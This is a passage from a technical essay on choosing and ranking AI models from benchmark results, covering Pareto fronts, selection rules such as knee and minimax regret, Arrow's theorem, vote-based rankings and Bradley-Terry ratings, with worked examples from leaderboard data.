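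With three or more metrics, a candidate can be on the front without setting a new best on any of them, so the program has to compare it with each candidate kept so far. Sorting the candidates first still helps, because no later candidate can then dominate an earlier one, and the program never has to remove a candidate it has kept. *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2005) analyses methods that sort first, for databases too big to fit in a computer's memory. For a leaderboard of 2,148 models, even comparing every pair takes only 2.3 million comparisons.

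### Why the front stops helping

The difficulty with many metrics is the number of candidates that remain. Suppose that the metrics are independent of one another and no two candidates tie. The expected size of the front for n candidates and d metrics is then

E(n, d) = Σ E(k, d − 1) / k, summed over k from 1 to n, with E(n, 1) = 1

Godfrey and colleagues state this result in terms of harmonic numbers and credit it to earlier work. It can be derived by sorting the candidates by one metric, best first. The candidate in position k is on the front if no candidate ahead of it beats it on all the other metrics, which means it is on the front of the first k candidates for those d − 1 metrics. That front has E(k, d − 1) members on average, and each of the k candidates is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability is E(k, d − 1)/k. With two metrics this is 1/k, so the tenth-cheapest model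 has a one in ten chance of beating the nine cheaper ones on the other metric.

| Independent metrics | Expected front, 16 candidates | Expected front, 2,148 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 35 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 101 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 225 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 415 |
| 7 | 14.6 | 660 |

Real metrics are rarely independent. The August front has nine members where the formula predicts 3.4, because models with a higher gain tend to cost more. Javaloy and colleagues counted 487 undominated models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, fewer than the predicted 660, probably because six of the seven metrics are benchmarks and a good model tends to do well on all of them. Tied scores also shrink a front, according to Godfrey and colleagues.

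They also give an approximation, (ln n + 0.577)^(d−1) / (d−1)!, but it is much too low here. It gives 438 for the leaderboard, so anyone using it would conclude that the metrics conflict more than independent ones would.

A front of 487 rules out 77% of the models, but the reader still needs a rule for choosing among the rest.

### Rules for picking one candidate

The simplest rule is the budget limit described earlier, under which any member of the front can win.

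Another rule is to choose the *knee*, the point after which extra spending brings much less improvement. One common way to find it is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the front and take the candidate farthest above it. On the August table, the line runs from GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) to Claude Opus 5 (High), and the knee is Qwen3.8 Max, 1.78 points above the line, just ahead of GLM 5.2 (Max) at 1.69. Measuring cost in cents instead of dollars doesn't change this result. But on a logarithmic cost axis, all seven models between the ends fall below the line, so the front has no knee by this definition.

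Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, tuned neural networks that replace slow chemistry calculations in astrophysical simulations, with prediction error and running time as the two objectives. Four network designs on four datasets gave 16 fronts, and on each they picked a configuration near the knee by hand. They consider this more robust than an automatic rule because the tuning is partly random. In five cases their pick was also the most accurate configuration. In the other eleven, the most accurate one would have cut the error by about 15% on average and taken about 170% more time. That looks like a poor trade, though some users might still want the extra accuracy because small errors can build up when a simulation calls the network at every step.

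A third approach is to choose the candidate closest to an ideal point that combines the best value on every metric, here a gain of 12.19% at $0.04. No such model exists, but the distance to it is easy to compute:

distance = √((gain shortfall / gain range)² + (extra cost / cost range)²)

The worst weighted shortfall from the previous section belongs to the same family, but it counts only the larger of the two terms. Javaloy and colleagues warn that rules of this kind are sensitive to scaling, and the August table shows the same sensitivity. If the ranges come from the nine models on the front, Qwen3.8 Max is closest, at 0.61. If they come from all sixteen, a dominated model again changes the winner. The expensive Claude Opus 5 (Max) widens the cost range, and GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) is closest at 0.443, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (High) at 0.447.

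*Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) compares such rules on the ranking quality and speed of search models. For both families of models, choosing the one closest to the ideal selected the most accurate end of the front. The *hypervolume* rule, which favours candidates that form a large rectangle with a bad reference point, selected a model further inside the front that was faster but significantly less accurate. Its choice can depend on the reference point. On the August table, with a reference of 0% gain, the largest rectangle belongs to GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) if the reference cost is $4 and to Claude Opus 5 (High) if it is $10.

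The remaining rule suits a buyer who knows the exchange rate only roughly. For a given rate, a candidate's *regret* is how far its weighted sum falls short of the best one. The buyer chooses the candidate whose largest regret, over all the rates that seem plausible, is smallest. Regret is always largest at one end of the range, so two calculations per candidate are enough. If a dollar is worth somewhere between 2 and 4 points of gain, the leading candidates compare as follows:

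| Candidate | Regret at 2 points per dollar | Regret at 4 points per dollar | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | 0.53 | 0.75 | **0.75** |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | 1.07 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |

GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) wins. It is not the best choice at any exchange rate, but it is never far from the best, which suits a buyer who must commit to a model before knowing how many points a dollar is worth. The buyer still has to use judgement to set the range of exchange rates, because a range from 0 to 10 points makes GPT 5.5 (High) the winner instead.

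| Rule | What the buyer supplies | Pick from the August table |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A limit of $1.00 | GPT 5.5 (xHigh) |
| Knee | A linear cost axis | Qwen3.8 Max |
| Closest to the ideal | Scales taken from the front | Qwen3.8 Max |
| Closest to the ideal | Scales taken from all sixteen | GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) |
| Least worst-case regret | A dollar worth 2 to 4 points | GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) |

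### How much the rules disagree

Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, tested this on a larger scale. The study's archive has 117 published fronts of quality against resources such as computing operations or running time, with a median of 11 models each. On the 96 fronts with a single resource, Ignatov applied eight rules that need no fitted curve:

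- the cheapest model;
- the most accurate model;
- accuracy per unit of cost;
- accuracy divided by the logarithm of cost;
- a budget in the middle of the range;
- the knee;
- a rule based on half the front's slope;
- a rule that accepts twice the best error.

The eight rules picked a median of five different models per front. The picks at the two extremes differed in resource use by a median factor of 19 and in error by a factor of about 3.3. On 29 of the 96 fronts, the extra resources cut the error by less than half.

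The 19-fold gap measures the length of published fronts, because the cheapest and the most accurate model are always the two ends of a front. It would be the same even if the other six rules all agreed. The count of five is better evidence of disagreement, since those six rules added a median of three models to the two ends.

Ignatov also multiplied the resource by 1,000, as when converting seconds to milliseconds. This changed the pick of one rule, accuracy divided by the logarithm of cost, on 94 of the 96 fronts. Switching to a smaller unit adds a constant to the logarithm, so differences in cost matter less. On the August table, gain divided by log₁₀ of cost picks the cheapest model on the front, GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh), when cost is in cents (4.28 / 0.60 = 7.1), and the best, Claude Opus 5 (High), when it is in tenths of a cent (12.19 / 3.25 = 3.75).

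Across the 117 fronts, a median of 62.5% of the models were not optimal at any exchange rate between error and resources, for the same reason that weighted sums cannot reach every model on a front. The exchange rate here is the proportional cut in error that is worth a given proportional increase in resources, and other definitions would give other shares. On the August table, the share is 56% if every dollar counts the same and 78% if every doubling of cost counts the same. The 62.5% therefore depends on the choice of logarithmic scales, but not on a theory of how error falls with resources. The count of five models, the 19-fold gap and the effect of units depend on neither.

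Ignatov's own recommendation rests on theory. In its simplest version, the theory assumes that error falls along a smooth curve towards a floor that more resources cannot lower. With one resource, the weight on that resource that minimises worst-case regret then leads to the model whose error is twice the floor. Ignatov scored this rule and eight others on 26 fronts where the recommended point was attainable. The derived rule came within a small tolerance on 96% of them, against 88% for twice the best error, 62% for the knee and 12% for always taking the most accurate model.

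These percentages are weak evidence about which rule is best, because they measure regret against the derived price itself. Ignatov calls the rule's own result a consistency check, and a statistical test did not distinguish it from the rules that use twice the best error or the knee. Ignatov also fitted the curve to simulated fronts that had no error floor, and the fit could still attribute nearly all the remaining error to one. A buyer who follows the rule might therefore stop spending when the error reaches twice a floor that doesn't exist.

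### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Published results usually include too little cost information for readers to draw a Pareto front. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this for agents by recording dollars and tokens beside accuracy. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Each candidate was a model with a reasoning setting and a *scaffold* (the prompts, tools and control logic around the model). The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

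The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team running the leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*, has paused adding new ones to work on measuring reliability, according to its website. The results are useful now for what they show about Pareto fronts.

More expensive runs were often no more accurate. The most expensive run was on the Pareto front in only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. On the website's list for SciCode, where agents implement scientific algorithms, o3 and o4-mini both scored 9.2%. A ranking by accuracy alone would show them as equal, although the o3 run cost $111.11 and the o4-mini run, which used a simpler scaffold, cost $1.74.

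On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the front, partly because of how Kapoor and colleagues draw it. They include only the candidates that a weighted sum can reach, on the grounds that a user can mix two agents by sending some tasks to each at random. They also add a point at zero accuracy and zero cost, since a user can always decide not to deploy an agent. More models would be on the front under the usual definition. The finding about the most expensive runs doesn't depend on the definition, because the most expensive run is on either kind of front only if it is also the most accurate.

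Whether a model was on the front of accuracy against cost also depended on whether cost was measured in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the front in one of the eight benchmarks it ran on with cost in dollars, and in three with cost in tokens. Dollar prices can change quickly (o3's fell by 80% after its release), so a front in dollars can go out of date even if no model has changed. A front in tokens is more stable, but buyers pay in dollars.

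Kapoor and colleagues tested four models with reasoning set low or off, and again with it set high. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs is a little too strong, because the 21 include ties. In any of these 21 where the higher setting also costs more, it is dominated, as Claude Opus 5 (Max) is in the August table.

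The scaffold could matter more than the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website use, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct scored 42.3% for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use scored 40.0% for $1,577. OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct and Anthropic's with Browser-Use, so a front drawn with only one scaffold would have favoured one company. Scaffolds written for a single benchmark were usually more accurate than a general-purpose one, but the general-purpose one was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

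### What a front hides

A front gives a model with a tiny advantage the same status as one with a large advantage. GPT 5.5 (High) is on the August front because it gains 0.07 points more than Claude Opus 4.7, for five cents more per task. If its measured gain had been 0.08 points lower, it would have dropped off the front, though the difference is too small to matter to any buyer. Readers can see such gaps in a plot of the front but not in a list of its members.

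A front also covers only what the evaluator measured. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to report how long agents take, but they ran so many at once that providers' rate limits would have distorted the times. Their fronts therefore can't show whether a cheap agent is slow or whether it takes harmful actions, which the researchers looked for separately in the logs.

A Pareto front leaves out models that narrowly miss it. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives a rating and a cost per turn for 39 models on Game Arena, a leaderboard on which language models play games. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rating of 356 at 13.17 cents, and Gemini 4 Argon has 361 at 7.24 cents, so Claude Fable 5.2 is off the front. But their 95% intervals, 349 to 364 and 354 to 368, overlap, and a repeat of the evaluation could reverse their order. Claude Fable 5.2 would then be on the front, though it would cost nearly twice as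 much for a few more rating points.

For most buyers this would change nothing, since they would choose the cheaper model anyway. It matters to a buyer who can't use the cheaper model, or who cares about something the plot leaves out. That buyer needs to know which models are just behind the front. One way to find them is to remove the front and repeat the same two steps on the remaining models. On the August table this gives a second front of six models, including Claude Fable 5 (High), which is 0.18 points of gain behind the leader. Only Claude Opus 5 (Max) is on neither front. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* more simply prints every model with its interval and cost, and marks the front in bold.

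## Average ranks, win rates and majority votes

A ranking can avoid both scales and exchange rates by using only the order of the candidates on each metric. The ranker treats each metric or test as a voter and combines the ranked lists as in an election. As with COPA's percentile ranks, neither the units nor the size of a difference matters.

### Counting positions and wins

Suppose there are m candidates and n tests, and rank_k(i) is the position of candidate i on test k, where 1 is best. Two common rules are:

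average rank(i) = (1/n) × Σ_k rank_k(i)

win rate(i) = (comparisons with other candidates that i wins, over all tests) / (n × (m − 1))

If no two candidates tie on any test, average rank and win rate always produce the same order. With m candidates, the one in position r on a test beats m − r others, so a candidate's win rate is (m − average rank) / (m − 1). The *Borda count*, which gives a candidate m − r points per test, also produces this order, as does COPA with equal weights and p = 1. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, note that most popular machine-learning benchmarks that rank by position use the win rate. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, is one of them.

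*Pairwise majority* compares candidates two at a time, and A beats B if A does better on more tests than B does.

The August table ranks models on two metrics, gain and cost. Qwen3.8 Max has the best average rank, 7.0, because it is tenth on gain and fourth on cost. Claude Opus 5 (High), GPT 5.5 (High), Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM 5.2 (Max) tie for second place with 7.5. The worst average rank is only 10.0, since the two rankings are almost the reverse of each other.

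The order of the models on the Pareto front depends entirely on the dominated models. Any two front models each win one metric against the other, so they tie head to head. One ranks above another only by beating more of the dominated models on both metrics. Qwen3.8 Max dominates three models, the four in second place dominate two each, and GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) dominates none, which gives it an average rank of 8.5. Without the seven dominated models, all nine front models would tie with an average rank of 5.

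A developer could exploit this by releasing inferior models. Suppose Anthropic released two more versions of Claude Opus 5 (High) that were slightly worse and more expensive than Claude Opus 5 (Max). Claude Opus 5 (High) would keep its average rank of 7.5 and Qwen3.8 Max would slip to 8.0, so Claude Opus 5 (High) would rank first.

Pairwise majority doesn't have this problem, but with two metrics it ties all 106 pairs in which neither candidate dominates the other. It needs at least three metrics to separate any pair that dominance doesn't.

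### What Arrow's theorem rules out

No rule based on positions avoids every fault of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this around 1950 for people's preferences, and the result applies equally to tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which amount to the following for a leaderboard:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any rankings that the tests might produce.
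- **Social ordering.** The result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every test puts A above B, the result does too.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single test whose order always prevails, whatever the other tests show.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B.

The theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more candidates and at least two tests. Each condition looks modest by itself, so it is useful to know which one a given rule breaks.

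| Rule | Condition it breaks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, win rate, Borda count | Independence | A third candidate can reverse the order of two others |
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering | A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A |
| Number of first places | Independence and weak Pareto | A model that is second on every test ties with one that is last on every test |
| One metric alone, such as net improvement | Non-dictatorship | The other metrics have no effect |

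The theorem covers only rules that use positions. It doesn't cover a plain average of raw scores, under which adding a model never changes the order of two others. But that average requires scores that can be meaningfully added, which is the problem that led to ranks. Arrow didn't think people's preferences could be added in this way. Test scores are often easier to compare, so a ranker with a defensible common scale has less reason to replace scores with ranks.

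### Three models and nine tasks

Zhang and Hardt give a small example of a broken independence condition. Three models take nine tasks, and then a fourth model joins.

| Number of tasks | Ranking with three models, best first | Ranking with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, models 1 and 2 tie at 10 wins each, and model 3 has 7. Zhang and Hardt divide the wins by the number of models, m, times the number of tasks, which gives 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. (Dividing by m instead of m − 1 doesn't affect the order.) With four models, model 2 leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16. The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but its rankings give 16/36. As a check, the wins of 16, 19, 9 and 10 add up to 54, the number of comparisons among four models on nine tasks. The error doesn't affect the conclusion.

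Model 4 is worse than model 2 on all nine tasks, so model 2 gains nine wins. Model 4 beats model 1 on three tasks, so model 1 gains only six. Model 1 now ranks below model 2, although it still does better than model 2 on six of the nine tasks. The extra wins are not evidence about how models 1 and 2 compare, because adding model 4 did not change their relative order on any task.

Pairwise majority keeps these comparisons separate but can't produce a ranking in this case. Model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. The fourth model doesn't change these three results, so the cycle remains.

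The winner also depends on how many points each position earns. If only first places count, model 1 wins with four, ahead of model 2 with three and model 3 with two. The Dowdall rule, which gives 1/r points for position r, also puts model 1 first, both before and after model 4 joins. Both schemes reward winning a task more than the Borda count does, and model 1 wins the most tasks.

### How often a new model reverses the order

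In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how often these reversals happen on two older language benchmarks, GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems). They started with two random systems, added the rest one at a time, and counted how often the order of the original two changed. They repeated this 50 times for each rule and averaged the counts. The Copeland rule in the table scores each system by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it.

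| Rule | Changes of order on GLUE | Changes of order on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Number of first places | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The Copeland rule is steadier than the Borda count because a new system can add or remove at most one win for each existing system, whereas under the Borda count it can add up to one win per test. Ranking by number of first places also looks fairly stable, but partly because it leaves so many systems tied. On GLUE, 25 of the 30 systems tied with another.

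The choice of rule also changed the rank of GLUE's human baseline, which some rules placed up to 13 places higher than the average score did. The baseline came second when entries were ranked by the number of tasks on which each came first, because humans were the best on several tasks.

Rules also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them by training a model on a benchmark's own test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures this by the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a dataset's test data puts the model first on that dataset. In the example with three models, model 3 needs two tasks to reach first place under the win rate. If it trains on two of the four tasks where it was last, it gets 11 wins and the others get 8 each. Under pairwise majority it needs three, because it has to turn a 2–7 defeat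 by model 2 into a 5–4 victory. The paper also proves that finding the smallest set of datasets is NP-hard under the Borda count and win rate, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. This gives only limited protection, because a developer can also cheat with a larger set.

### Tests that disagree more make the ranking less stable

Zhang and Hardt also asked whether some benchmarks are more fragile than others. They measure a benchmark's *diversity*, meaning how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models:

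diversity = 1 − 12S / (n² × (m³ − m))

Here S is the sum of squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. The result is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if many tasks rank them at random. The example with nine tasks and three models scores 0.96, and so do the two columns of the August table.

They measure *sensitivity* as the largest change in the ranking that a computer search could produce through changes that shouldn't matter. For benchmarks that rank by win rate, they first ranked the best 20% of models alone. The search then tried to disturb that order as much as possible by choosing which of the remaining 80% to add back.

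Adding a model to a benchmark that averages scores doesn't change how the other models rank, so they replaced some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on a task by the same proportion, which has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. The search could leave 1% or less of the original answers on some tasks, which cuts their weight to a hundredth or less.

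Benchmarks with more diverse tasks were more sensitive. Among the seven that average scores, the correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that swapped places was 0.96. The search could reverse 54% of the pairs among the top 100 models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, and 12% of the pairs on SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13. Among the eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, the correlation was 0.61. In more than half of those eleven, some model could move by at least half the length of the list (six places on a list of 13).

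The figures describe the worst case the search found, not what usually happens when a new model is added. A real leaderboard wouldn't cut one test's weight to a hundredth of another's. Zhang and Hardt also fitted their line to data that included two artificial benchmarks at the extremes, one that repeats a single task 100 times and one with random scores.

If all tests rank the models in the same order, neither reweighting the tests nor adding another model can change that order. A leaderboard can therefore be stable because its tests all measure much the same thing, in which case a buyer with different needs learns little from having several tests.

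### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

Gordienko and colleagues look for conditions under which majority voting works. They use HELM's records for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and treat accuracy, answering time and answer length as voters. On formal logic, the three models discussed earlier form a cycle:

| Comparison | Winner | Metrics on which it wins |
|---|---|---|
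| GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 | GPT-4 | Accuracy and length |
| Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 | Qwen1.5 | Accuracy and time |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Time and length |

At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is less alarming than it looks, because the search covered every set of three metrics out of six and every set of three models out of 22, about 30,000 combinations per subject, and one cycle was enough to count. Even random rankings of three models by three metrics would form a cycle only 5.6% of the time. So cycles exist in nearly every subject, but this doesn't mean that any particular comparison is likely to contain one.

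Average rank avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average position on accuracy, time and length. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a single model reversed the order of two of the original 15. On world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's.

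Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle any combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. One helpful pattern is the *single peak*, where the models fit along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric has one best model and its scores get worse in both directions from there. The line must be the same for all the metrics, but their best models can differ.

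The results for questions on human ageing fit this pattern, with the models lined up in the order GPT-4 (1106), GPT-4 (0613), GPT-3.5. GPT-4 (1106) is the most accurate, and accuracy falls along the line. GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and GPT-4 (0613) does best on length. Each metric has a different winner, but GPT-4 (0613) beats each of the other two models on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 (1106) by the same margin.

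The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. The argument has three steps:

1. Order the metrics by where their best models are on the line, and take the middle metric.
2. Compare its best model with any model further left. The middle metric and all those with peaks to its right favour its best model, which is a majority. The same holds for models further right, so this model beats all the others.
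3. Remove that model. The remaining models still fit the line, so the same argument finds the next one, and so on down the list.

Majority voting then also meets Arrow's remaining conditions. Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, 3,486 settings in total. In 1,426 of them (41%), the metrics had single peaks on a shared line in all 57 subjects. In 1,620, every subject met at least one of three sufficient conditions: the metrics have single peaks on a shared line, they agree on how to split any group of models into better and worse, or their rankings differ by at most one pair.

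This result counters pessimism about rankings, but it is weaker evidence for anyone who cares about trade-offs, because four of the six metrics were nearly identical ways of counting correct answers. The shares below are of separate subjects, for sets of three metrics.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majority gives a consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics, and time or length | 82.39% | 99.94% |
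| One accuracy metric, time and length | 39.79% | 80.84% |

In the middle row, two nearly identical metrics outvote the third almost every time. The ranking is consistent because it is roughly the accuracy ranking, and time or length hardly counts. A benchmark can therefore give accuracy a majority of the votes without publishing any weights, by measuring it in several ways. To correct this, Rofin and colleagues suggest either giving each group of related tests one shared vote or combining the tests within each group before combining the groups.

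The 41% also depends on how the ranker breaks ties. Gordienko and colleagues broke them alphabetically. In reverse alphabetical order, 1,342 settings passed, and 1,208 passed in both orders. When they broke ties at random, about 30% passed. Larger sets of models pass less often. With three metrics, the share of single-peaked subjects fell from 93% for sets of three models to 23% for sets of nine.

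Majority voting often gives a consistent ranking even when the condition fails. With nine models and three metrics, it did so in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random rankings. When the ranking is inconsistent, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other, which is enough to choose a winner. If none does, the ranker can take the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group, and choose from it according to the application's priorities.

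One study tested majority voting on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, with seven classifiers ranked by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The three rankings were not single-peaked on any dataset. Majority voting still gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, it narrowed the seven classifiers to a shortlist.

A majority vote is also sensitive to small differences, because it ignores margins. Gordienko and colleagues took the MMLU cases where accuracy, time and length gave a consistent ranking, and allowed every model's time to vary by up to 10%. The winner was certain to stay the same in 86% of those cases, and the full order in 67%.

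### Consistent models and specialists

Rank-based rules also favour a particular kind of model. Tschalzev and colleagues studied TabArena, a benchmark that tests 27 models on 51 datasets. The models make predictions from tables of data, such as customer records, and the leaderboard reports five overall measures, including average rank and Elo. To find out what these measures favour, Tschalzev and colleagues added imaginary models to the results.

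One was the model mentioned earlier, which came sixth on every dataset but first both on average and on Elo. Another came first on some datasets and last on the rest. Even when it came first on more than half the datasets, it missed the top ten on four of the five measures.

Among 28 models, one that ranks first on half the datasets and last on the rest has an average rank of 14.5, compared with 6 for a model that always ranks sixth. If the first model still ranked last whenever it didn't rank first, it would need to rank first on more than 81% of the datasets to have the better average.

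The exception among the five measures is the harmonic mean rank:

harmonic mean rank(i) = 1 / ((1/n) × Σ_k 1/rank_k(i))

By this measure, the model that is first on half the metrics and last on the other half gets 1.9, and the model that is always sixth still gets 6. The measure orders models the same way as the Dowdall rule. First places count heavily, and a twentieth place counts almost the same as a last place.

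Tschalzev and colleagues propose a separate count for models with unique strengths. It works in three steps:

1. On each dataset, find the model with the lowest average error over repeated splits of the data.
2. Use a statistical test to find which other models are not significantly worse than it.
3. If there are none, the best model is *irreplaceable* on that dataset.

By this count, 9 of the 27 models are irreplaceable on at least one dataset. TabICLv2 is irreplaceable on nine datasets. CatBoost, an older method based on decision trees, is much weaker overall but still irreplaceable on some. RealMLP led the leaderboard when TabArena first appeared because it seldom did badly, but it is irreplaceable on none of the 51 datasets and matches the best model on only two.

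The count relies on significance tests, which can miss real differences when there are few repetitions, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. The count also breaks the independence condition. If somebody submitted a trivially changed copy of TabICLv2, the two would match everywhere and neither would be irreplaceable. Tschalzev and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a near-copy of the leader gets no credit for its high average. To protect the original, they also offer a version that credits the model that reached the top performance first.

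Whether a ranking should reward consistency depends on how the reader will use it. A company that needs one default model for many datasets, and can't test alternatives on each, should prefer the model that is always sixth, because the specialist would perform badly on nearly half of them. Tschalzev and colleagues agree that ordinary averages work well for this purpose and for software that builds models automatically.

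A team with one dataset and time to try several models can discard any that do badly, so a model that occasionally ranks last wastes little more than the time taken to try it. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that such a team start with a reliable default, then try the models that most often match the best, and then the irreplaceable ones. A team choosing by average rank would leave out CatBoost, even though CatBoost beat every other model on a few datasets.

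### Fifteen rankings of the same scores

In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) tested how much the ranking rule matters on MTEB, a large public leaderboard for embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, which is useful for search and for sorting documents. MTEB compares them on hundreds of datasets and usually ranks them by a simple average.

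Gjorgjevikj and colleagues applied 15 ranking schemes to its scores from December 2025, combining five methods with three ways of setting weights. The methods include the weighted sum, TOPSIS, and a version of PROMETHEE II that counts wins and, with equal weights, gives the same order as the win rate. One way of setting weights makes them all equal, and the other two calculate them from the scores.

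They also varied the datasets. If two datasets produced almost identical model rankings (a correlation above 0.9), they put them in one group, then drew one dataset from each group. This keeps near-identical datasets from being counted several times. They call a model fully robust if its position stays stable when both the scheme and the datasets change.

The schemes often agreed about the best model. Qwen3-Embedding-8B came first under all 15 schemes for classification in English, French, German and Spanish. For matching sentences with their translations, bge-m3 was fully robust in all five languages the study examined closely. Lower-ranked models moved much more. In French clustering, where a model has to group similar texts, several mid-ranked models changed rank depending on the scheme and the choice of datasets.

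The correlation with MTEB's own ranking was 0.93 to 0.97 for classification, but 0.45 to 0.72 for English clustering and 0.50 to 0.92 for retrieval (finding relevant documents). Someone who picked a retrieval model by its average-score rank could therefore have chosen quite differently under another reasonable rule.

Some of the apparent robustness comes from a lack of data. German, Spanish and Hindi each had only one clustering dataset, so every scheme reproduced that dataset's order. The study marks models ranked this way as robust to the ranking scheme, though not to the choice of datasets. Across all nine tasks, the study recommends only llama-embed-nemotron-8b as a general choice in all five languages, because it was among the top ten in more tasks than most others. Like TabArena's average rank, that standard rewards consistency. When Gjorgjevikj and colleagues counted only first places,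 no model stood out in more than two of the nine tasks.

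## Ratings fitted to comparisons and incomplete results

Average ranks and win rates work best when every candidate has been run on every test, but results are often incomplete. Users of a public arena compare two models at a time, and developers publish scores on whichever benchmarks they ran. In these cases, rankers use a statistical model that gives each candidate a single strength, chosen to best fit the available results. These strengths are called *fitted ratings*.

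### One strength per model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for comparisons in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

With equal ratings, A wins half the time. A 100-point lead gives A a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Arena multiplies its raw strengths by 400, which makes them look like chess ratings, and adds 1000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe this step as purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

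Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula but change after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points, where P is its probability of winning under the old ratings, and the loser drops by the same amount. With K = 32, a win between two equally rated models moves each rating by 16 points. Recent games therefore count more, and the same results in a different order give different ratings. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once and finds the ratings that make them most probable.

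A fitted rating accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, so a model that met only strong rivals is not penalised for losing more often. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the models in the same order as the win rate and therefore has the same faults. In Zhang and Hardt's example, adding model 4 would put model 2 above model 1 under Bradley-Terry too.

### How a circle disappears

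Suppose users compare A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The best-fitting ratings predict as many wins for each model as it actually had. Each model won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three get the same rating, which predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pair. A reader who sees only the ratings can't distinguish this from a case where every pair split 50 to 50.

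If the circle is uneven, the models get different ratings, but their order can contradict the votes. Suppose A beats B by 70 to 30 and the other results stay the same. A now has 110 wins, C has 100 and B has 90, and the fitted ratings are about 1023, 1000 and 977.

| Pair | Votes | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 70% | A wins 57% |
| B against C | B wins 60% | B wins 47% |
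| C against A | C wins 60% | C wins 47% |

The leaderboard would read A, C, B. In two of the three pairs, voters preferred the model that it ranks lower.

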